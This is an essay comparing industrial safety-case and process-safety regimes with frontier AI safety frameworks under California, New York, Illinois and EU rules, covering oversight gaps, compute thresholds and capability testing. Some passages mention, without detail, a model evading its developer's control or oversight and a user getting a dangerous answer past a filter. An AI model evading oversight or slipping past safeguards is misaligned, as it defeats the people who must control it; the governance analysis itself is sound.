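# Where industrial safety plan regimes do and do not fit frontier AI

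## What are self-written safety plans, in industry and in frontier AI?

A self-written safety plan is a document, required by law, in which a firm describes its own hazards and controls. Airlines and the operators of offshore platforms, chemical plants and nuclear reactors all have some version of this duty, and a government agency checks what they write. Since 1 January 2026, California has imposed a similar duty on the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. New York and Illinois have passed close copies of the California law, and the European Union has its own version. Supporters of these laws cite the industrial regimes as precedents. How well those precedents apply to AI depends on what an industrial plan involves, and writing the document is a fairly small part of that.

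### Three ways to write a safety rule

A prescriptive rule requires specific equipment, such as a given type of relief valve on a boiler or a certain number of lifeboats on a ship. An outcome rule sets a result, such as a limit on pollution from a chimney, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan for and manage its risks. The firm studies its own operation, decides what could go wrong, chooses its own controls and writes all of this down.

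Prescriptive rules work well when sites are similar and officials know what should be installed. Outcome rules need a measurable result, which is hard to find for rare disasters because a platform that has gone twenty years without an explosion may be well run or just lucky. Regulators usually turn to management-based regulation when neither condition holds. Its weakness is that the regulator sees a description of the safety measures, and that description can be wrong. A firm may write an excellent plan and ignore it, or follow a plan written in good faith that overlooks a fatal hazard. Most of the protection therefore has to come from what happens to the plan after the firm writes it.

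### The offshore safety case, step by step

In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's public inquiry was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 led to an EU directive, after which Britain rewrote its rules as *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), which cover the plan from an installation's first design to its dismantling.

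The operator begins by identifying hazards. The regulations define the event to avoid, a "major accident", broadly enough to include any fire or explosion with a significant potential to kill or seriously injure people on board. The operator has to work out the possible causes for its own platform, because the regulations do not list them. The safety case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that the operator has identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident and assessed the likelihood and consequences of each.

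The operator then lists the safety-critical parts of the installation, including software. These are the parts whose failure could cause a major accident and those meant to prevent or limit one. An independent verifier comments on the list and examines the equipment, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier expresses. Nobody may verify something they have been responsible for. But the legal duty stays with the operator. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive on the preceding set of rules, says the verifier has no duties. British safety law asks firms to make risks "as low as is reasonably practicable". In practice, a firm must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

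The operator of a new production platform must send two documents to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which acts jointly with a government minister. The first is a design notification, sent early enough for their comments to affect the design. The second is the safety case, sent at least six months before operation starts.

The operator may not run the platform until the authority has accepted the safety case. If the authority notifies the operator that it considers the proposed measures insufficient, the operator must not start operations, or must stop them if they have already begun.

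Once the safety case is accepted, the operator must also follow its procedures wherever they affect health, safety or the environment, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. The operator has a defence if following the plan would have been more dangerous than departing from it and there was no time to revise the plan. Copies stay on the installation, where inspectors can compare the plan with what the crew does. HSE has marking schemes for these inspections, such as its *Thorough review inspection guide*, which describes satisfactory and unsatisfactory performance in the periodic review that every operator must carry out.

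Revisions follow the same pattern as the first submission. An operator planning a material change sends the authority a revised safety case at least three months beforehand, and the revision has no effect until the authority accepts it. HSE assesses only the parts that cover the change. The authority can also demand revisions, giving reasons and allowing at least 28 days. If it rejects the revised safety case, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform must then stay shut.

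### Four relatives

Other industries keep most of these steps but drop or change some. The EU's Seveso directive applies to sites that hold more than a listed tonnage of dangerous substances. The largest sites write a safety report much like the offshore one. Authorities examine the report and must prohibit operation where the precautions are seriously deficient, but the directive does not require every site to wait for formal acceptance.

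A nuclear safety analysis is the most demanding kind of self-written safety plan. The applicant for a reactor licence analyses a set of possible accidents and shows that the plant would withstand them. The regulator checks the calculations against its own detailed technical criteria, so the applicant writes the plan under many prescriptive rules.

An aviation safety management system describes an organisation more than an aircraft. An airline sets out how it will spot hazards, assess them, check that its controls work and train its staff. Separate rules govern the design of the aircraft, so the airline does not have to show from scratch that the design is safe.

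The US chemical process safety programme dates from the 1990s and is split between the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Plants that hold more than set quantities of listed chemicals must analyse their processes, write operating procedures, investigate near misses and send the environmental agency a risk management plan. Neither agency has to accept the plan before the plant runs. This makes the programme the industrial regime most similar to the American AI laws, and shows that the British offshore model is not the norm for every hazardous industry.

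### A frontier AI framework in the same steps

Developers wrote such plans before any law required them. A frontier AI framework, as these plans are now called, is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within a year. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), made these frameworks mandatory for large developers. The legislature's stated reason was that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

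SB 53, too, defines the event to avoid. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
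- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far higher than the offshore one, where the prospect of a single death can be enough. An AI accident that killed ten people would fall outside the definition unless it could have done much greater harm.

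To identify hazards, a developer sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The developer then tests each new model against the threshold using question sets, practical tasks, and sometimes trials that compare novices with and without the model's help. SB 53 requires a framework to cover thresholds and their assessment, but the developer picks the thresholds, designs the tests and interprets the scores.

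One broad kind of control limits what users can get from the model, by training it to refuse, filtering out dangerous requests, and monitoring accounts. The other protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever holds them can run and alter it. The framework must also address models the developer uses only internally, including the possibility that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

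The two kinds of plan start to differ at submission. A developer in California publishes its framework on its own website. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, it also publishes a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This report is AI's closest equivalent to an offshore safety case because it covers one model, while a framework covers all of the developer's frontier models. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from internal use of its models, by default every three months.

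Under SB 53, nobody accepts or rejects the developer's framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy, but the developer makes that decision. An offshore operator must *demonstrate* that it has found the hazards and that its measures are suitable, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to *describe* how it approaches them. Going by the text alone, a developer that candidly described weak thresholds would seem to comply.

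Two safeguards carry over to SB 53. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But SB 53 creates no inspectorate to detect breaches. The state learns of them from published documents, incident reports or employees, whom the law protects if they come forward. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says the Californian design trusts companies to devise their own risk management and empowers government to verify their claims. The first half of that description fits the statute better than the second, and the study concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

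The rules for revision are also less strict for AI developers than for offshore operators, who need permission before a material revision takes effect. A developer reviews its framework at least once a year and writes its own criteria for updating it sooner. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can loosen a safeguard before explaining why.

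### Who has to write one, and what a breach costs

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by John Bailey, describes all three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each law covers a "frontier developer", one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must write a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the main penalty clause in each law names only the large ones.

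The required contents are nearly identical too. Besides thresholds, safeguards, the deployment review and internal use, a developer must explain in its framework how it draws on recognised standards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, responds to critical safety incidents (the legal term for events it must report), keeps the framework up to date and makes sure its staff carry it out. New York requires somewhat more, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic.

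California's bill was stricter before it met opposition. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, its sponsors responded by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) expected the resulting law to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

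New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the act into line with California's and gave rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in that department may make further rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Until it does, the regulator has to read the public copy on each developer's website. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier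 model in the state. This filing is a registration rather than an operating licence, because the act gives the office no power to refuse it on safety grounds.

Illinois adopted the same filing requirement and added an annual audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on compliance and internal controls, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated and notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit. The audit is a real addition, but its scope is narrower than the offshore verifier's.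 The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute and its own framework, and the act does not require an assessment of whether the framework's thresholds are any good.

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one. That threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and there is no revenue test. Providers can meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show compliance by other means. Signatories write a framework that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They also define in advance what level of risk they will accept,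 which the state laws do not require. They send the European Commission's AI Office the framework and, normally by the time of release, a report on each model. The Commission has no power to approve a model before release, but it can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict or recall one. It can fine providers for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code.

As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the state laws in force. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and some of its duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The text of the act shows that the framework requirement is one of those later duties. In Europe, providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

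| Instrument | Who must write a framework | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Starts 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
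| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ widely. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum is about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, a developer that skips the disclosure filing also faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a company of that size.

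Even so, the general approach is spreading. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. Its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The two plans side by side

The table compares the British offshore plan with the duties AI developers face under the state laws and the EU code, including those that have not yet taken effect.

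| Part of the plan | Offshore safety case | Frontier AI framework | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Operator demonstrates that it has found every major accident hazard | Developer describes its own capability thresholds and tests | Partly |
| Required level of safety | Risk as low as is reasonably practicable | None in the state laws; EU signatories set their own | **Missing** |
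| Independent check of controls | Verifier examines the equipment | Illinois audit of compliance from 2028; some outside testing of models | Partly |
| Submission | To the regulator, six months before operation | Developer's website; in the EU, also the AI Office | Partly |
| Acceptance | No operation without it | None | **Missing** |
| Duty to follow the plan | Yes, under criminal law | Yes, under civil penalties | Yes |
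| Routine inspection | Government inspectors on site | None in the state laws; the European Commission can evaluate models | **Missing** in the US |
| Revision after a material change | Regulator accepts it first | Developer publishes it, in the US within 30 days afterwards | Partly |
| Power to halt operation | Regulator can prohibit or suspend | None in the state laws; the European Commission can restrict or recall | **Missing** in the US |

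## When does a difference between industries defeat a lesson?

Some, but not all, of the missing entries in that comparison weaken the industrial precedent. Counting differences cannot settle whether the precedent applies, because any two industries differ in many ways. Regulators require hazard plans from the operators of both nuclear reactors and seafood factories, though the two have little in common.

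A lesson from industry is a claim that some mechanism works under certain conditions. A difference between industries defeats the lesson only if it removes one of those conditions and no real organisation could supply that condition another way, using tools that exist or nearly exist. Even a striking difference does not matter if every condition still holds. If a condition is missing but an organisation could supply it another way, the lesson may survive in an altered form.

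Similarity does not guarantee that a lesson will transfer, either. Fish processors in Canada and the United States face much the same hazards, and both countries require them to write hazard plans, but only Canadian regulators approve the plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, think the likely reason is that the US Food and Drug Administration lacked the resources to review every plan beforehand. Advance approval requires enough reviewers, however similar the industries are. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) similarly advises regulators to fit a rule to the problem, the industry and their own capacity to enforce it.

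### One lesson worked through

One lesson is that a firm must revise its safety plan after every serious incident. In industry, an accident exposes a hazard that the plan overlooked or a control that failed. Investigators find the cause, the operator changes the plan, and the change makes a repeat less likely. This works only if serious incidents happen before the worst one does, and somebody notices and reports them. Investigators must also understand the cause well enough to know which control to change, and the operator must still have control over whatever caused the harm.

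The difference between AI software and a steel oil platform doesn't affect any of these conditions, but AI's shorter accident record does affect the first. Regulators of the earliest nuclear reactors also had few accidents to learn from, and a developer can learn from near misses and from tests in which a safeguard fails. The rule could therefore apply "after every serious incident or serious test failure". The lesson still holds with this wider trigger, as long as the failures in testing resemble what would go wrong in use.

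Finding the cause is harder, because researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. But a developer may not need a full explanation to act. If a user got a dangerous answer past a filter, the developer can strengthen the filter and search its logs for similar attempts.

The lesson partly fails on the last condition. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, which is more than an offshore operator can do. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, a revised plan may improve the developer's next model but cannot change the copies other people already hold. The same lesson can therefore hold for one model and fail for another, so a general claim that AI is different does not settle whether the lesson applies.

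### When a plan is the right kind of rule

Some of the features that people cite against the comparison are reasons to use plans. Coglianese and Lazer sort regulatory problems by how much it costs the government to measure the harm, or a good proxy for it, and by how much firms differ from one another and change from year to year.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
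| **Harm cheap to measure** | Equipment rules or outcome rules | Outcome rules |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Equipment rules | Planning rules |

The case for planning rules in the bottom right-hand corner also depends on firms usually knowing better than officials how their own operations could go wrong. Food safety is one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which cannot detect microbes. Laboratory tests can detect them, but the meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. Processors also vary so much that no single list of equipment would suit them all.

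Critics of industrial comparisons point out that AI changes quickly, that its risks are uncertain and that developers know far more about their models than any official does. These differences can be taken as reasons to make developers write plans, but they don't show that the plans will work. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, drew on earlier research to compare several regulatory tools and concluded that planning rules are more useful where technology changes fast and the risk is poorly understood, but that the same conditions make such rules harder to enforce. An official who cannot measure a danger will struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

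### How varied is frontier AI?

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which only work if officials know in advance where the road will go. They prefer planning rules combined with constant human oversight, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore but needs a person at the other end. Their main reason is that AI is so varied. Its uses include cancer screening, driverless cars, social media feeds and chatbots, and the harms differ as much as the uses do. The models also differ in architecture, data and training.

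This is convincing for AI as a whole but weaker for the frontier laws, which cover only a handful of companies. Those companies build broadly similar systems, sell them in similar ways and publish similar lists of catastrophic risks. They are much more alike than the facilities under the US workplace rules on chemical processes, which numbered more than 25,000 when Coglianese and Lazer wrote and ranged from drug factories to wastewater plants.

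Two parts of the argument still apply to frontier AI. Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a kind of variety, and frontier models change a great deal from year to year. A single general-purpose model also has so many uses that a uniform performance test is unlikely to cover them, as Coglianese and Crum argue.

The small number of firms also weakens the case for relying on plans that regulators don't approve in advance. Coglianese and Lazer say that advance approval becomes too expensive when each reviewer has many sites to cover. A frontier AI regulator would have few plans to review, although each would take real expertise. Where every developer faces the same problem, such as preventing the theft of model weights, officials could write one specific rule for all of them. Coglianese and Crum would accept fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to respond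 to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. They also suggest that a regulator might even have to approve the firm's plan for AI tools with a bad record.

### What the regulator has to supply

A planning rule also depends on the firm planning honestly and then carrying out the plan, and the firm may have reasons to do neither. Coglianese and Lazer model these as two decisions. Before planning, the firm compares the cost of planning, C, with the payoff it expects from acting on the results, E(M). When it later decides whether to carry out the plan, it knows the actual payoff, M.

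- If E(M) is greater than C and M is positive, the firm will plan and act without any law.
- If E(M) is less than C but M would be positive, the government needs to enforce only the planning.
- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then has to be made to act.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the government must enforce both steps. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

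Enforcement here means an expected penalty (the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection) large enough to change the firm's decision. But forcing firms to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. In one of the study's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. Its expected payoff is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the expected payoff falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning.

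AI developers face a similar temptation not to test. If a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer's own framework may require it to add safeguards or delay the release. Developers still have reasons to test, including their reputations and fear of disaster, but California's fines are too small to add much incentive.

American food safety programmes show that plans can remain non-compliant when a regulator lacks the means to check them. The Food and Drug Administration inspected each fish processor only once a year and looked at a single product line. The line was not running during about half of these visits, so inspectors could review only the paperwork. Three years after the programme began, most processors' plans still did not comply with the rule.

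The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. They could see whether staff were following the plant's safety plan, but they did not have the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review every plan in their areas.

Firms had little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors were unlikely to notice, especially if it would be expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a firm's plan is valuable because the firm knows more than inspectors do, but that the same knowledge lets it leave out the worst hazards. Coglianese and Crum worry that AI firms could likewise "go through the motions", and they call for audits by regulators or outside parties who can see how a firm trained its models.

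### Evidence that required planning changes what firms do

Planning rules have still changed firms' behaviour. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used the differences between states as a natural experiment, comparing changes at plants under these laws with changes elsewhere, across just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) cites a companion chapter in which Bennear found a reduction nearly 60,000 pounds greater than at comparable plants.

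One of these laws, in Massachusetts, required factories to write a plan but not to follow it, and the plans stayed confidential. Even so, in a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The theory behind the law was that factories forced to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals would find some that saved them money.

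Public and private interests overlap less for AI developers. A developer has its own reason to protect model weights, which are among its most valuable assets. But it loses sales by holding back a finished model, and a duty to plan would probably not be enough to make it do so.

Other evidence on management-based schemes is mixed. Coglianese and Nash summarise four studies, some of voluntary programmes, with results ranging from clearly positive effects to none. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined one federal programme and reported environmental gains, but many of these predated the programme.

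A difference in pounds also doesn't measure how long the improvement lasts. Some experts at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe expected the largest benefits to come later, when a firm next designed a product or production process. Plans can also become outdated, which is why Coglianese and Crum want firms to keep updating them. Bennear's figures come from factories' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

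The larger gap concerns rare catastrophes. Bennear could compare pounds of chemicals across thousands of plants. But if an industry has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and planning halves it, the chance of a decade without one rises only from about 90% to about 95%. An observer would learn almost nothing about whether the plans had worked from ten years without a catastrophe. The National Academies acknowledge that the effect of regulation on catastrophic risk can be hard to establish. They also observe that regulators tend to combine planning rules with rules for particular dangers, so even a good safety record would not show what the plans had contributed.

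### Borrowing the idea and borrowing the method

Comparing industries can be useful even when a rule from one would not suit the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from the first atomic bomb to domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that non-state actors play a large part in developing it, and that people disagree about its risks.

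Hatz accepts that the differences are significant but finds that much of the research drawing on nuclear history does not depend on close similarity. Researchers take concepts from that history, use its failures as warnings, and cite its bolder proposals to show that ambitious policies deserve consideration. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one of the reviewed works warns that rivals may view an AI proposal the same way if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

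These are sensible uses of history, but they give little support to a statute. A legislature that requires AI developers to write safety plans because chemical plants write them is copying a policy, and Hatz recognises that this requires closer similarity between the industries than borrowing a concept or a warning does.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, hold AI safety cases to that stricter standard. Two influential papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, introduced AI safety cases by pointing to the use of safety cases in established industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that the industrial record is evidence for AI safety cases only if they adopt the industrial methods as well as the name.

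Feakins and colleagues mainly object to when AI researchers write safety cases. Industrial engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system, so much of the argument concerns decisions they made along the way. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for the moment of deployment, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where testing is only one step in an argument that rests mostly on careful engineering decisions. They also criticise a proposal to turn safety cases into hard standards, because flexibility is much of the reason for having safety cases.

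One reply is that AI needs new methods. An engineer can calculate from drawings how much weight a beam will bear, but nobody can work out a model's abilities from its design, because the model acquires them during training. A safety argument therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues agree that AI needs new techniques, but point out that developers make choices affecting safety long before release. For example, a developer can alter the training process to limit what a model can contribute to a weapon, or consider the risks of a design that makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow.

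The test for transfer narrows this disagreement. An industrial safety case can improve a design partly because engineers have to defend it while they can still change it cheaply. New kinds of tests may replace load calculations as evidence, but a test at the end of training comes too late for developers to make cheap changes. The British offshore rules give engineers that chance by requiring an early design notification, whereas California's report on a new model is due only at release.

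Feakins and colleagues are therefore right about timing, but their argument does not show that a late safety case is worthless. Supporters of a late safety case would need evidence from AI, because they could no longer rely on the record of the nuclear or aviation industries.

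## Can AI danger be measured the way industrial hazards are?

Regulators turn to planning rules when harm is hard to measure, but industries that plan this way still depend on a few simple numbers. The tonnes of chemicals stored at a site determine whether it must write a full safety report. Food processors use temperature readings to check whether a batch is fit to ship, and nuclear regulators use a calculated frequency of core damage to help judge reactor designs. In AI laws and company frameworks, the candidates for these roles are training compute, capability thresholds and risk estimates, respectively, but all three are less closely tied to harm than the industrial numbers are.

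### Tonnes, temperatures and core damage

A hazard proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for danger in a rule. The EU's Seveso directive uses the tonnage of each listed substance at a site and sets two thresholds for each substance. A site that reaches the lower threshold is "lower-tier" and has basic duties, such as notifying the authorities and adopting an accident prevention policy. A site that reaches the higher one is "upper-tier" and must write a full safety report. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia.

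A site could stay just under the limit for several substances at once, so the directive has an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its upper-tier threshold, Q, and adds the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

If the total is 1 or more, the site is upper-tier. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia would calculate its total like this:

| Substance | On site | Upper-tier threshold | Fraction |
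|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 15 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 0.6 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 100 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **1.1** |

The chlorine and ammonia together put the site in the upper tier, though neither would alone. The operator does the sum three times, once each for health, physical and environmental hazards, adding only the substances that pose that kind of hazard. Chlorine and ammonia are both poisonous to breathe, so they count together under health. The operator can ignore a substance if the site holds no more than 2% of its threshold (half a tonne for chlorine) and it is located where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

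Tonnage tracks harm because a leak cannot release more chlorine than the site holds, and a tonne of chlorine is equally poisonous in any factory, now or in ten years. An inspector can check the figure against the size of the tanks. A firm can lower its score by storing less, which makes the site safer, or it can argue about what counts. EU officials were asked, for example, whether the operator of a warehouse with 20 tonnes of very toxic substances could exclude 15 of them as goods in transit. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2016) confirmed that the directive can apply even when a site exceeds a threshold only briefly.

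Tonnage is still a rough proxy. It doesn't reflect how well the firm runs the site or how many people live nearby. The list of substances can also be wrong. When the European Commission proposed the current directive in 2010, it expected that linking the list to the EU's chemical classification system would add some substances with no major-accident hazard and omit some that had one, so it proposed a way to correct the list. These errors are tolerable because tonnage only determines which firms must write a full report, and the report itself deals with the particular site.

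Food processors use a number that is much more closely connected to harm, called a critical limit. It is a value they must meet at a step where they control a hazard. Counting microbes takes too long, which was part of the trouble with meat inspection, so processors measure temperature instead. A common British standard is to keep the centre of the food at 70°C for two minutes. At that temperature, about 20 seconds kills 90% of *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, so two minutes gives six successive 90% reductions and leaves about one bacterium in a million alive. Laboratories established this relationship through experiments that anyone can repeat. Processors also get the temperature reading while they can still reheat the batch or throw it away.

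A reactor's core damage frequency is the expected number of times per year of operation that its fuel would overheat and suffer severe damage. Analysts cannot measure it directly, so they calculate it using a method that nuclear engineers developed before they had many accidents to learn from. They list the events that could start an accident, then multiply the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems fail to stop it. For example, if a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, that sequence adds one in a million per year to the total. Analysts add up many such sequences, and US regulators compare the result with a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

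The result is an estimate, but many of the inputs are measurements. Plants keep records of how often pumps, valves and diesel generators fail. Engineers also have drawings of the whole plant, so they can trace how one failure leads to another.

### What training compute measures

Compute thresholds (10^26 operations in the American state laws, 10^25 in the EU) determine who has to comply, much as Seveso tonnages do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common first measure for picking out models that need closer oversight, but notes that there is no standard way to measure it. A developer can work out a model's compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

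A threshold of 10^26 operations is largely a measure of spending. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach it. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, and reaching the European threshold would cost about $14 million. Among models built in the same year with similar methods, the more expensive ones are usually more capable, so a spending threshold identifies roughly the right companies.

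Compute is hard to use as a measure of danger because its relationship to ability keeps changing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 about 27 months later. If chlorine behaved this way, 2.5 tonnes in early 2029 would be as dangerous as 25 tonnes are now, and the Seveso thresholds would need constant revision. Falling chip prices make the problem worse by letting more developers afford any given amount of compute.

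R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed the effect. It performed about as well as OpenAI's leading public model, o1, on many mathematics and coding tests. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For the model on which DeepSeek built R1, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

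Developers and users can also make a model more capable after training. The state laws count fine-tuning towards the threshold, but not the operations a model uses to answer questions. Modern models can work through many intermediate steps before answering, so a user who pays for more steps, or runs many copies at once, can get better results from the same weights. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined similar improvements, including better prompting and access to tools. Most raised test scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

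A compute threshold can still be useful for deciding who must write a framework, as long as somebody can correct it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. California's law relies on a state department to recommend changes to the definition each year. But compute would be a poor guide to which safeguards a model needs, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different abilities.

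### From a test score to a claim about risk

Developers choose safeguards by testing what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by a research group that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds as the first common element. But the companies use different scales. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's own capability levels, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control and the four kinds of weapon covered by the EU code. AI has no common unit like the tonne, so one company's tiers can't be compared directly with another's.

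A developer that reports a model as below a threshold infers from poor test scores that the model lacks an ability, then that it could not give an attacker much help, and finally that the risk is low. Each step needs its own evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for giving no argument to connect its evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

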